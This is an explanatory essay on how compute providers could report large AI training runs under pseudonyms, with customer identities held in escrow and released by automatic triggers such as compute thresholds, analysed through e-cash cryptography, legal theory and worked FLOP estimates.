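# Automatic triggers for revealing who is behind an AI training run

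## How a training run can be reported without naming the customer

Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips that run together for weeks or months. Some developers own the chips, but many rent them from a compute provider, usually a cloud or data-center operator. The provider therefore knows which customers have enough hardware to build a powerful model, often before anyone else outside the project does. Since 2023, researchers and the US government have proposed that providers share some of this information with a regulator. But a customer's name is commercially sensitive when combined with the size and timing of its project, and most customers who rent on this scale have probably done nothing to warrant a regulator's attention.

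A provider can file a pseudonymous report, which identifies the training run (the computation that produces or further trains a model) by a stable code instead of the customer's name. The provider locks away the customer's verified identity, called the escrowed identity, so that nobody can read it until a set condition holds. Releasing it to the authority entitled to see it is called unmasking. An automatic trigger is an event, defined in advance, that causes unmasking without anyone weighing the particular case. Choosing that event is the hard part, since a bad choice exposes harmless customers or leaves the worrying ones hidden.

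### One customer, from sign-up to first report

Tarn Labs, an invented company with sixty staff in Toronto, plans to train a language model and opens an account with a US compute provider. The provider asks for its registered name, its owners and its bank details, and checks them against public registers. A careful provider might do this for any large customer. Under this scheme, the provider also assigns Tarn a code, say K-4471, and stores the verified details in an encrypted file under that code. It can split the decryption key into shares so that no single holder can open the file alone. The choice of key-holder matters a good deal, because whoever holds the key, whether the provider, the regulator, a court or some independent body, might be able to open the file early.

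Tarn then rents 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that fills AI training. The provider can estimate the total from its own invoices:

*total FLOP ≈ chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of the peak reached*

An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training, and 60 days is about 5.2 million seconds. If Tarn's software keeps the chips at 40% of their peak, the run comes to roughly 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

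Suppose the regulator wants to hear about every run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The first report then contains very little: customer K-4471, about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, H100 chips, starting 1 March, ending around 30 April. The regulator learns that the run exists and how large it is. If K-4471 starts another run in the autumn, the regulator can connect the two, which it could not do with anonymous reports. (Tarn could still look like two customers if it also rented from a second provider that issued its own codes.)

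The code may hide the customer's identity less well than it seems to. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, considered a threshold at about the compute used to train GPT-4 and expected it to catch only a handful of models at the time, though more each year. With so few candidates, a regulator that reads the trade press and knows which provider sent the report could probably guess some of the names. If a company trains on its own chips, the code hides nothing, because the company sending the report is also the customer. The code protects a firm like Tarn much better, especially once many such firms are above the threshold.

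### What the provider sees and what stays hidden

The table below shows how much a provider could report without prying. The first three columns summarize findings from *Governing Through the Cloud*, for which Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six commercial ones. The last column, added here, shows where each kind of information would go in a scheme like Tarn's.

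| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? | Place in a pseudonymous scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card data, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it | Escrowed identity |
| Chips ordered and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all | Report |
| Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed | Provider's own check on the report |
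| How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed | Provider's own check on the report |
| Code, training data, training settings | No | Does not arise | Neither |

The report relies mainly on billing records, which are hard to fake and which the provider already has. The compute a customer rented is the most they could have used to train a model, but the records don't show what they used it for. Tarn's 23 million chip-hours could have gone into training one big model or twenty small ones, or into answering users' questions with a model that Tarn had already finished.

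To tell these apart, the provider has to look at how the machines behave. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier-scale training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of traffic among the machines and little traffic to or from the internet. Providers often already collect such data to tune their services. Heim and colleagues describe research in which software trained on records of over 3,000 chip-based workloads distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy.

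That figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and none of the "customers" was trying to hide anything. Heim and colleagues also point out that even a 5% error rate may be too high when each false positive goes to a regulator. Pseudonymity makes these false positives less harmful. If the provider mistakes Tarn's question-answering service for a training run, the regulator receives a wrong entry about K-4471, and the provider can correct it later without anyone having connected it to Tarn. The mistake does serious harm only if it also sets off a trigger that reveals Tarn's name.

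The last row of the table matters most for the choice of trigger. Providers design their services so that they normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data, and their terms generally forbid looking without permission unless the law or the health of the cluster requires it. The finished model may be stored on the provider's disks, but the provider doesn't normally open it. The provider can report how large Tarn's run was, but not whether the resulting model is good at writing poetry or at breaking into computer networks.

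Some recent chips offer a possible way around this. They include a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, in which a customer can run a computation and prove a chosen fact about it while keeping the rest secret. Tarn could in principle prove that it had run a certain safety test and got a certain result. In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that nobody had yet fully validated these techniques in production, so a scheme that depended on them would run the risk that the engineering doesn't work.

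### Proposals that name the customer

The idea of tying customer checks to a compute threshold comes largely from Egan and Heim, who credit Microsoft and other researchers with earlier calls for something similar. They borrowed the model from banking, where know-your-customer rules require banks to establish who their clients are. They propose a cut-off in total FLOP, which government and industry would revise as training methods improve. Providers would calculate each customer's FLOP from billed chip-hours. Customers below the cut-off would not have to identify themselves, but a customer approaching it would have to identify itself and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, before crossing it.

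The provider keeps a record of customers' identities and reports to the government only those customers who match a "high-risk" profile that the government has set. The profile could include a place on a US sanctions or export-control list, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more compute than current leading models need.

This is already a form of conditional disclosure, and in one respect it protects the customer more than a pseudonymous report would. Under Egan and Heim's plan, the government would hear nothing about Tarn unless Tarn matched the profile, whereas a pseudonymous scheme would show it Tarn's run from the start. But their plan also keeps the regulator from seeing the overall pattern of large runs, and it leaves a lot to the provider's judgement, since someone at the company has to decide whether a board's ties to a foreign country are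 "significant".

The US government chose a blunter design. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI of October 2023, called for providers to report foreign customers who train very large models, with the line at 10²⁶ operations. The draft rule that followed in January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have put the customer's name in the very first report. (The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

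The full text, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* reproduces, shows what this would have meant for Tarn. Within 15 calendar days of the deal, or of learning that the deal fell under the rule, the provider would have had to send the department:

- Tarn's name and every other name it trades under, its address, and its beneficial owners, including anyone with at least 25% of the company
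- its means of payment, down to the credit card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- its email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses from which its staff logged in to run the account, with the date and time of each login
- the estimated number of operations in the run, its expected start and end dates, and the type of chip
- how Tarn protects the finished model against theft, and any serious security breach in the past four years

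The department could then have asked for more information, and the provider would have had another 15 days to answer. The rule would not have covered a US company with only US owners. The text also did not specify exactly which models counted, because the department planned to set the technical conditions in later notices.

The draft rule keeps information about the customer and information about the run in separate parts of the report. A pseudonymous version could put the customer information in escrow and leave the run information almost unchanged. The breach history would need care, because if the press had covered a theft of Tarn's model, that one line would identify Tarn. The draft encouraged privacy-preserving data analysis only for providers seeking an exemption from the general identity checks, and that exemption explicitly did not extend to reports of large training runs.

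Cloud companies fought the identity checks. Their two main complaints, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record, were that the checks would cost a great deal and that sophisticated actors would get past them with fake identities. The second complaint is, if anything, more serious for an escrow scheme. Officials who receive a name with the report can compare it with what they know and may notice that something is off, but a false name in a sealed file can go unnoticed until the trigger fires and officials need the real one. Escrow therefore needs stricter checks at sign-up than open reporting does. Heim and colleagues suggest the kind that banks use for high-risk clients, which can go as far as commissioning intelligence reports on a company's owners.

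### Where things stand

The draft rule never took effect. The Department of Commerce (2024) accepted comments until 29 April 2024. Gibson Dunn's *Two Weeks In* records that President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the reports on training runs, on his first day in office in January 2025. The identity checks rest on an older order from January 2021, so the revocation did not by itself remove their basis. AGORA lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, and no final version or formal withdrawal seems to have followed.

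No known law, bill or pilot has compute providers report training runs under a pseudonym. A small or unpublicised trial could exist, but the public proposals all use customers' names. So does the remote-access rule of November 2026. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) says that exporters need records of who owns a data center's customers under that rule. Heim and colleagues come closest to staged release. They suggest that regulators could get high-level usage figures on request, while detailed records stay confidential unless enforcement or a court case requires them. Under their proposal, a person still decides when to open the records, and the customer has no pseudonym. Evidence on how automatic unmasking would work therefore has to come from comparisons with fields such as banking, sanctions screening and air travel. Compute monitoring also faces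 legal objections.

Four events are plausible triggers for opening Tarn's file: its training run crosses a compute threshold, a test shows that its model has dangerous capabilities, its name or an owner's name matches one on a sanctions list, or an investigator traces an incident to the model. The provider could detect a threshold crossing or a list match from records it already keeps. It ordinarily has no way to learn what Tarn's model can do, or what the model has done since leaving the data center.

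## What makes a trigger automatic, and how to judge one

A trigger has four parts: an event, the evidence for it, someone who records that evidence, and a consequence. In the scheme where Tarn Labs is identified only as K-4471, the consequence is always that the regulator gets to read Tarn's sealed file. The evidence and who records it vary a good deal between the four candidate events.

| Event | Evidence | Who records it |
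|---|---|---|
| The run crosses a compute threshold | Billed chip-hours and an estimate of chip speed | The compute provider |
| A test shows a dangerous capability | Test results, and a view on how bad is too bad | Whoever runs the test, possibly Tarn itself |
| A name matches a sanctions list | The escrowed identity and the published list | The provider records the identity, a government writes the list |
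| An incident traces back to the model | A report, logs, perhaps a forensic investigation | A victim, an investigator or Tarn |

A trigger is automatic if two officials with the same record must always reach the same answer about whether to open the file. "Release the name if the recorded total is at least 10²⁶ FLOP" is automatic, but "Release the name if the run poses a serious risk" is not, because two honest officials could read the same report on K-4471 and disagree.

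The test covers only the step from record to result, so a trigger can pass it even if making the record took judgement. Suppose the rule is "release the name if an accredited laboratory has certified a dangerous capability". Any two clerks given the certificate will release the name, but someone at the laboratory had to decide what counted as dangerous, and a colleague might have decided differently.

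In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal theorist Schauer (1991) gives the more everyday example of a police officer who may ticket anyone driving faster than 55 miles per hour. She can't choose the limit or excuse a driver with a good reason, but she still has to find out how fast the car was going. Similarly, an automatic trigger shifts the dispute from whether to unmask a customer to whether the record is right, which gives whoever keeps the record much of the power that the official has lost.

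### Mathematics alone

Designers of anonymous systems have found several ways to reveal an identity when it should be revealed and keep it hidden otherwise. These differ mainly in how much a person could influence the result, and the strictest comes from electronic money.

A digital coin is a string of bits, so its owner can copy it and spend it twice. Finney's *Detecting Double Spending* describes a fix in which the bank puts a serial number on each coin and shops check with the bank before every sale. But this lets the bank see where each customer shops. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990) describes a coin that hides its owner's identity unless she spends it twice.

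Call the owner Alice. Her identity, for this purpose, is her account number with a counter attached, written in binary. She splits it into two halves:

- the left half is a random string of bits, *a*
- the right half is *a* XOR *identity*, where XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree

If the identity is 1011 and the random string is 0110, the right half is 1101. Either half alone is random noise, but combining the two with XOR gives back 1011.

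Alice builds many such pairs into one coin, each with a fresh random string. The finished coin contains *k* pairs. (Chaum and colleagues write *k*/2, because they count all the pairs Alice prepares, and only half go into the coin.) When she pays a shopkeeper, Bob, he picks left or right at random for each pair, and Alice opens that half. This gives Bob enough to check the bank's signature on the coin, but he never gets both halves of any pair. Later he sends the coin and the opened halves to the bank, which credits his account and keeps the record.

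Now Alice spends the same coin with another shopkeeper, Charlie, who makes his own random picks. If his picks differ from Bob's in even one position, the bank holds both halves of that pair and can work out Alice's account number. She escapes only if Charlie happens to repeat all *k* of Bob's picks, and each repeat has a chance of one half. So:

*probability of exposure ≈ 1 − 2⁻ᵏ*

With ten pairs she escapes about once in a thousand attempts, and with twenty about once in a million.

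The formula holds only if Alice put her real identity into the pairs. The bank can't check this by looking at the coin, because it must sign the coin in disguised form so that it can't recognise it later. Instead, Alice prepares twice as many pairs as she needs, and the bank makes her open a random half of them before it signs the rest. If she fakes most of the pairs, the bank will almost certainly catch one. If she fakes only one or two, she may get past the bank, but the remaining genuine pairs will probably still expose her.

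No official weighs anything here. A bank manager who dislikes Alice can't extract her name from a coin that she spent once, and no amount of computing power would help him. (A manager who likes her could still ignore a match, so the mathematics protects honest customers more firmly than it punishes dishonest ones.)

### Verified code

Few real rules are as simple as "don't spend the same coin twice". Schwartz, Brumley and McCune (2010), in *A Contractual Anonymity System*, set out to enforce a much wider range of rules. They had online services in mind, such as chat rooms for victims of violence, where users want anonymity and the operator needs some way to deal with abusers. A user and the operator agree on a policy in advance, in the form of a function:

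*f*(messages) → ALLOWED or VIOLATION

A separate machine, the accountability server, holds the list that links each user's anonymous credential to a real identity. When the operator believes a user has broken the policy, it submits the offending messages. The server checks that a registered user signed them, runs the function, and returns the identity only if the answer is VIOLATION. This took about a third of a second in the prototype. Neither side can change the policy without the other's agreement.

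The server's owner can't read the list, because special hardware encrypts it so that only the agreed program can open it. Both sides can verify that the machine is running that program. Users therefore have to trust a chip and a few tens of thousands of lines of code, which is a weaker guarantee than electronic cash offers. A determined attacker with physical access might break the chip, and if the owner switches the server off, nobody can identify anyone. Schwartz and colleagues suggest backup connections, tougher hardware, or splitting the job among several servers so that an attacker would have to break more than one.

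The policy might match messages against a forbidden pattern, such as the signature of known malware. It might count complaints and release the identity once a set number of different users have flagged a message. Or it might treat as a violation any message that a named police agency has marked as one. Under that last policy, a police officer makes the decision and the software only carries it out, so the presence of software is not evidence that a trigger is automatic. Schwartz and colleagues also say they did not try to model a "morality function", and a rule such as "unmask anyone whose model is dangerous" would need something close to one.

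Their system has trouble with rules about patterns of behavior, because the operator can't tell which messages came from the same user. Pseudonymous reports mostly avoid this problem, because a program can add up all the runs that one provider reports under K-4471.

### Clerks and judges

A clerk could apply the same policy word for word, much as bank staff report every cash transaction above a set sum. The clerk would open K-4471's file if, and only if, its recorded total exceeded the threshold. A faithful clerk passes the two-officials test as well as the server does. But a clerk can forget or take a bribe, and Tarn's only protection is the threat of punishment afterwards. On the other hand, a clerk may notice that someone typed 10²⁷ instead of 10²⁵ and call to check.

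Leaving the decision to a judge fails the test by design, because a judge weighs the strength of the suspicion against the harm that exposure would do, and two good judges may reach different decisions. US courts do this kind of weighing when a plaintiff wants the name of an anonymous defendant.

Heavy use of cryptography doesn't change this. *Seldom* (Wagner, Matzutt and Henze, 2026) describes a network based on Tor, which hides users' addresses by passing their traffic through several relays. The network keeps an encrypted identity for each user's connections. A police agency that spots suspicious traffic files a request with reasons, and a consortium of independent bodies votes on it. If enough members agree, they jointly decrypt the identity and give it only to the agency. A log records every request and becomes public after a delay.

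Seldom uses mathematics to control who can decide and to record what they did, but the members still weigh each case, so the design is closer to a judge than to an automatic trigger. Wagner and colleagues want members to have this discretion, partly so that someone could refuse if an agency went after a journalist who criticises the government.

*A Revised Classification of Anonymity Levels* (Pleva, 2012) calls anonymity *revocable* if a trusted party, the identity manager, can reveal who a user is. Anonymity is *forfeitable* if there is no such party and the user's own misconduct exposes her. Electronic cash is forfeitable and Seldom is revocable. Contractual anonymity fits neither category well, because the server holds the list as an identity manager would, but the server's owner can't read it.

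Pleva does not count anonymity as forfeitable when there is a single identity manager, since that party could reveal a name without waiting for the event. By this standard, Tarn's anonymity is revocable whatever the trigger, because the provider knows who K-4471 is. An automatic trigger can limit when the regulator learns the name, but Tarn still has to trust the provider.

### Could an AI trigger work like electronic cash?

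It is mostly true that double-spending is self-executing because the evidence arises inside the payment system, while all four AI triggers depend on outside facts that someone has to record. However, this contrast oversimplifies electronic cash.

The bank has to store the opened halves from every deposit and compare each new coin with the old ones. It also relies on shopkeepers to send honest records. Chaum and colleagues noticed that Alice could buy something from Bob and then describe the purchase to Charlie, a shopkeeper colluding with her, who would send the bank an exact copy of Bob's record. The bank would know that one of the shopkeepers was lying, but not which, and it couldn't trace the coin. Their remedy is to give each shopkeeper a fixed set of picks that differs from every other shopkeeper's in many positions.

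So people have to keep records in electronic cash too. The difference is that spending a coin creates the evidence, because Alice can't spend it without handing over the halves that may later expose her.

The compute threshold comes closest to this. Tarn can't train a model without using chips, and the provider meters the chips anyway. Customers could use prepaid tokens, each good for 10²³ FLOP, with a cryptographic scheme that exposes anyone who spends more than a thousand of them. Schwartz and colleagues mention a similar technique, *k*-times anonymous authentication, as a way to catch users who send more than a permitted number of messages. But the scheme would depend on accurate metering, so someone would have to make sure that a token really buys 10²³ FLOP and that no chip runs without one.

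The other three events don't produce their own evidence in this way. A dangerous model can cost as much to train as a harmless one of the same size. Even if a chip could prove that Tarn had run a safety test, someone would still have to choose the test and the pass mark. Nothing in the data center changes when a government adds one of Tarn's owners to a sanctions list, or when a stranger uses Tarn's finished model to break into a hospital's network.

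The realistic options for an automatic AI trigger are therefore verified code or a clerk, either one working from a record that a person or company made. Choosing between them probably matters less than getting the record right, since both will act on the record even if it is false.

### Why use a rule at all?

Legal scholars have long debated a closely related choice between rules and standards. A rule ("no faster than 55") fixes the answer in advance, while a standard ("drive safely") leaves the official to decide what it requires in each case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to settle the details beforehand. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for people who want to know what they may do and for the officials who judge them afterwards.

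Rules are therefore worth writing when the same question comes up often. The case for automatic triggers is weaker if only a handful of customers a year train models large enough to report, because a panel could perhaps review each of them for less than it would cost to write a good rule.

A better argument for automatic triggers is that customers may not trust the panel. In *Playing By the Rules*, a review of Schauer's book of that name, DeCew (1994) picks out two reasons Schauer gives for following a rule even when it produces a bad result. Rules guard against decision-makers who are biased, ignorant, incompetent or confused, and they limit decision-makers' power. Tarn might well accept some risk of being unmasked by mistake if it knew that no official could open its file out of curiosity or to help a competitor with friends in government.

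Kaplow also distinguishes between whether the law settles its content in advance and how detailed that content is. "Above 10²⁶ FLOP" is a simple rule, and "above 10²⁶ FLOP, unless a university is training a weather model" is a more complicated one, but two clerks applying either one would reach the same result, provided somebody had defined "university" and "weather model". So if a trigger exposes too many harmless customers, the regulator can try a more detailed rule before leaving the decision to a judge. However, each exception takes work to write and gives customers a new category to pretend to belong to.

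### Wrong by what standard?

Any trigger simple enough to apply will catch some customers it shouldn't and miss some that it should. Schauer illustrates this with the minimum driving age. Lawmakers want responsible drivers and use the age of sixteen as a stand-in for responsibility. The rule is over-inclusive because it bars some fifteen-year-olds who would drive well, and under-inclusive because it lets many reckless adults drive. We can call these results mistakes only if we know that the rule's purpose is responsible driving.

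A regulator might want Tarn's name for several purposes:

- to know who is able to build the most powerful models
- to reach a developer before a dangerous model spreads
- to stop sanctioned people and companies from renting chips
- to find out who is responsible after something has gone wrong

(If the aim is only to learn how many large runs take place and how big they are, the regulator needs no names at all.)

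Whether a trigger gives the right result depends on its purpose. In a hypothetical case with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a group of hospitals trains a huge model to read medical scans and exceeds the threshold, while a sanctioned arms maker trains a small model to steer drones and stays far below it. The hospitals lose their pseudonym and the arms maker keeps its own. Both results are right if the purpose is to know who can build the most powerful models, but wrong if the purpose is to enforce sanctions.

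A statement of purpose helps in judging a trigger only if it is independent of the trigger. The simplest way to write one is to say what the regulator will do once it knows who is behind a training run. If the stated purpose is just "to know who trains above 10²⁶ FLOP", a trigger at that threshold fits by definition, which doesn't show whether the trigger is any good.

Officials who know a rule's purpose will want to correct its mistakes as they come up. Schauer compares two ways of doing this, using the example of a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems harmless, while stretching the rule to keep out bears and pigs seems to claim more authority. The difference is probably greater for unmasking. Keeping a customer's file shut after the trigger has fired does the customer no harm, though it may harm the people the regulator set out to protect. Opening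 the file before the trigger has fired breaks the promise on which the customer signed up. In either case the trigger is no longer automatic, because two officials might disagree about when to step in.

### Counting the wrong unmaskings

Once the purpose is clear, it is possible to count how often a trigger exposes the wrong people. Precision is the share of unmasked customers whom the regulator was right to unmask:

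*precision = targets unmasked ÷ (targets unmasked + harmless customers unmasked)*

Suppose 10 of 10,000 customers are true targets, and the trigger fires for 95% of the targets and 1% of everyone else. On average it exposes 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 targets and 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 harmless customers. Precision is 9.5 ÷ 109.4, or just under 9%. About ten harmless customers lose their pseudonym for every true target exposed.

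Harmless customers outnumber targets by about a thousand to one, so a trigger that wrongly flags even a small share of them will name far more harmless customers than targets. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Right unmaskings | Wrong unmaskings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Trigger catches every target | 10 | 99.9 | 9% |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |
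| False alarms rise to 5% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |
| Only 100 customers in scope, including all 10 targets | 9.5 | 0.9 | 91% |

Reducing false alarms changes the result a great deal, whereas better detection hardly affects it. The 5% row uses the error rate that Heim and colleagues thought might already be too high for reports to a regulator. The last row is the most encouraging for AI, because few customers train very large models and a trigger could apply only to them. But that row optimistically assumes that every target is among those customers. All these inputs are invented, since there are no real false-alarm rates to use instead.

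Precision doesn't count the targets that a trigger misses. A regulator who unmasked one obvious target every ten years would have 100% precision, so precision needs to be reported with the detection rate. Precision also counts every wrong unmasking equally, although Tarn would lose much less if its name went to one official with a duty of secrecy than if it reached the newspapers.

### Gaming from both sides

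These sums assume that customers behave the same way whether or not the trigger exists, and some of them won't. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily work out how it applies to what they plan to do, and that this favors rules over standards. A speed limit is meant to work this way, but a clear unmasking trigger also lets customers work out exactly where to stop to avoid being identified.

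A trigger is gameable by avoidance if a customer can keep it from firing while carrying on with the activity that worries the regulator, and loses less by doing so than it gains from secrecy. If Tarn trains a smaller model to stay under a threshold, the trigger has changed what Tarn does, and the regulator may be quite happy with that. If Tarn instead trains the original model in pieces under two accounts, it is carrying on with the same activity and has changed only the paperwork.

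A trigger is gameable by false triggering if a rival can set it off against a customer who has done nothing to warrant it, for less than the exposure is worth to the rival. A competitor of Tarn's might gain a lot if Tarn were investigated halfway through a 60-day run, even if its name never leaked.

Designers of anonymity systems have had to deal with both avoidance and false triggering. Charlie's copied record is a case of avoidance in electronic cash. False triggering was the more embarrassing problem, because in the basic version the bank could frame Alice as a double-spender, so the evidence could have no legal force. Chaum and colleagues fixed this by having Alice add a digital signature when she withdraws the coin. The bank would have to forge that signature to frame her. Wagner and colleagues likewise assume that attackers will try both to escape identification and to frame innocent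 users.

Contractual anonymity can also fail to stop attackers and can expose people unfairly. The prototype treats each computer as a separate identity, so a well-funded attacker can get more identities by buying more computers. If the policy unmasks a user after a set number of complaints, enough people acting together can expose someone they dislike, although one person complaining many times can't.

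AI triggers differ in whether they are easier to avoid or to set off falsely. To push K-4471 over a compute threshold, a rival would have to get into Tarn's account and run up an enormous bill, so the main danger with a compute threshold is avoidance. An incident trigger that fires on any unverified report is much easier to set off falsely, because a false report takes almost no money or effort. The regulator can require proof before the file opens, but the trigger then works more slowly and depends on an investigator's judgement about what counts as proof.

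## Crossing a compute threshold: how it is measured and where it is set

A compute threshold is the simplest of the four triggers to write down. The regulator picks two levels, a lower one for reporting and a higher one for unmasking. The provider files a pseudonymous report on any run it expects to pass the lower level. It releases the customer's name if the run's cumulative compute, meaning all the FLOP it has used so far, reaches the higher one:

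*unmask at the first time t when C(t) ≥ T*

Here *C(t)* is the compute used by time *t* and *T* is the unmasking level. The provider reported Tarn Labs' run because it was above 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose *T* is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The trigger has to count only compute that Tarn has used. The first report on K-4471 already estimated the whole run at about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the unmasking level, so if estimates counted, Tarn would lose its pseudonym on the day the provider filed the report. But counting used compute means that the regulator may learn the name very late. A run of total size *S* reaches the unmasking level *T* after a fraction *T/S* of its work, so Tarn would complete 91% of its training first, with about five days left. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would reach the same level at 30%. If the purpose is to reach a developer before a dangerous model spreads, the trigger gives useful warning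 only for runs that far exceed the level.

Cumulative compute is the total number of operations performed, while installed capacity is the number of operations per second a cluster could perform at full speed. The 2023 US executive order used both, covering training runs above 10²⁶ operations and, as Ansari (2026) describes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with fast networking. Reaching that capacity takes about 100,000 H100 chips. Tarn's 16,000 fall well short, yet they pass 10²⁵ FLOP in under three weeks. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 also has a capacity threshold. A capacity trigger could fire as soon as a customer signs the contract, without an estimate of how heavily the chips will be used, but it would also identify a customer who rented a huge cluster and left it idle.

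### The date depends on an assumption

The provider can keep a running total with the formula used for Tarn's first report: chips × time × peak speed × utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers the same formula for checking whether they fall under the EU's AI Act. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

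A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips has a combined peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, based on the Commission's figure of 989 teraFLOP (989 × 10¹² FLOP) per second for each chip.

| Utilisation | FLOP per day | Days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6 × 10²³ | 39 |
| 40% | 3.4 × 10²³ | 29 |
| 50% | 4.3 × 10²³ | 23 |

The chips and the bill are the same in every row, but the crossing date varies by more than two weeks. Whether Tarn is unmasked at all depends on the assumed utilisation. Its run starts on 1 March with 16,000 chips. At 50% utilisation it reaches the threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 13 April, and at 40% on 24 April. At 30% the run ends at about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the threshold, so Tarn keeps its pseudonym.

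Better measurement would help only partly. Some providers record how busy each chip is, but a chip can be busy moving data without doing much arithmetic. The peak speed is also uncertain, because an H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers used for the 989 figure. The European Commission counts all operations equally whatever the number format, and the provider doesn't normally see which format the training run is set to use.

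Developers have another method, which avoids utilisation altogether. For the common kind of large language model, the guidelines give the approximation

*C ≈ 6 × P × D*

where *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust it. If Tarn trains 300 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, the total is 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Tarn could use this to dispute the provider's figure, though it would have to disclose the size of its model to do so.

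The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. That tolerance is reasonable when the result only leads to discussions with a regulator who already knows the developer's name, but it is a serious problem when the result determines whether to reveal who the developer is. An estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a 30% margin ranges from 2.3 to 4.3 × 10²⁵, so two honest clerks could make defensible assumptions and reach opposite answers about Tarn's file.

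The regulator could fix this by writing the assumption into the rule. If every run counts as having 40% utilisation at the 16-bit peak, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP becomes 21 million H100-hours, which anyone can check against an invoice. Tarn could work out the date itself before signing the contract. The rule would be somewhat unfair, since a customer with inefficient software would lose its pseudonym for compute it never performed, and the regulator would have to publish a conversion rate for each new chip. It is probably still worth adopting, because compute is such a rough guide to danger that a 30% measurement error hardly matters, whereas arguing over every file would defeat the point of an automatic trigger.

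### What counts towards the total

A company does a lot of work on its rented chips besides the main training run. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table applies this rule to work that Tarn might do, and its last column is a judgement about what the provider could tell from outside.

| Tarn's activity | Counts under the EU guidelines? | What the provider would probably see |
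|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Yes | A long, steady load on many chips |
| Fine-tuning on specialised data | Yes | A shorter training job |
| Generating private training data | Yes, including data Tarn throws away | Much the same load as answering users' questions |
| Generating training data that anyone can access | No | The same |
| Safety tests | No | The same |
| Training a separate model that scores answers | No | A shorter training job |
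| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No | Training jobs of various sizes |

The data rule includes the compute used to generate samples that are later discarded. If Tarn has a model write 100 sample answers and keeps the best ten for training, the compute for all 100 counts, because Tarn needed all of them to find the ten.

Only some of the compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, counts toward the threshold. Compute used to update the model counts, and compute used to generate the attempts presumably does too, because the attempts are private training data. The Commission excludes compute used to train a separate reward model, which scores the attempts. How to count a failed run needs some interpretation. If Tarn abandons a run and starts again from nothing, the lost compute probably doesn't count, since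 nothing from that run went into the new model except what the staff learned. If the run crashes and Tarn resumes from a saved copy, the compute used up to that copy presumably counts.

A provider can't make most of these distinctions from its billing records. It could ask Tarn to declare which jobs to exclude, but would have no good way to check the answers. Counting every chip-hour is simpler but catches more harmless customers, including those who use a lot of compute for safety tests.

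The rule must also specify whether compute is totalled per model or per customer. The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of the main training run through all later development by the same company, so the count never resets. At 30% utilisation, Tarn would finish its run below the threshold but could cross it the following winter through routine updates. The provider might not know which later jobs belong to which model. It could add up everything under K-4471, but then a customer who trained twenty unrelated models of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would lose its pseudonym without having trained a large model. The provider would undercount if Tarn started from a model it had trained at another provider, because the EU total includes the earlier compute but the current provider has no record of it. Ansari rates billing data as ready for use today and identifies this gap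 between providers as its main limitation.

### Where governments have put the line

No government has set a compute threshold for revealing who is behind a training run. Existing thresholds determine which developers have legal duties, and those developers deal with the regulator under their own names. These thresholds are useful as evidence of how much training compute lawmakers think makes a model large.

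The EU has the lowest compute threshold in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers book their chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main training run begins.

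A developer can try to rebut the presumption by sending the Commission evidence, such as test scores, that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission decides whether to accept it. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue in the meantime. This arrangement wouldn't work unchanged for an unmasking trigger, because officials can't forget a name once they have read it. Tarn would have to make its case under its pseudonym before the file opened, and someone at the regulator would have to weigh it, so the trigger would no longer be automatic.

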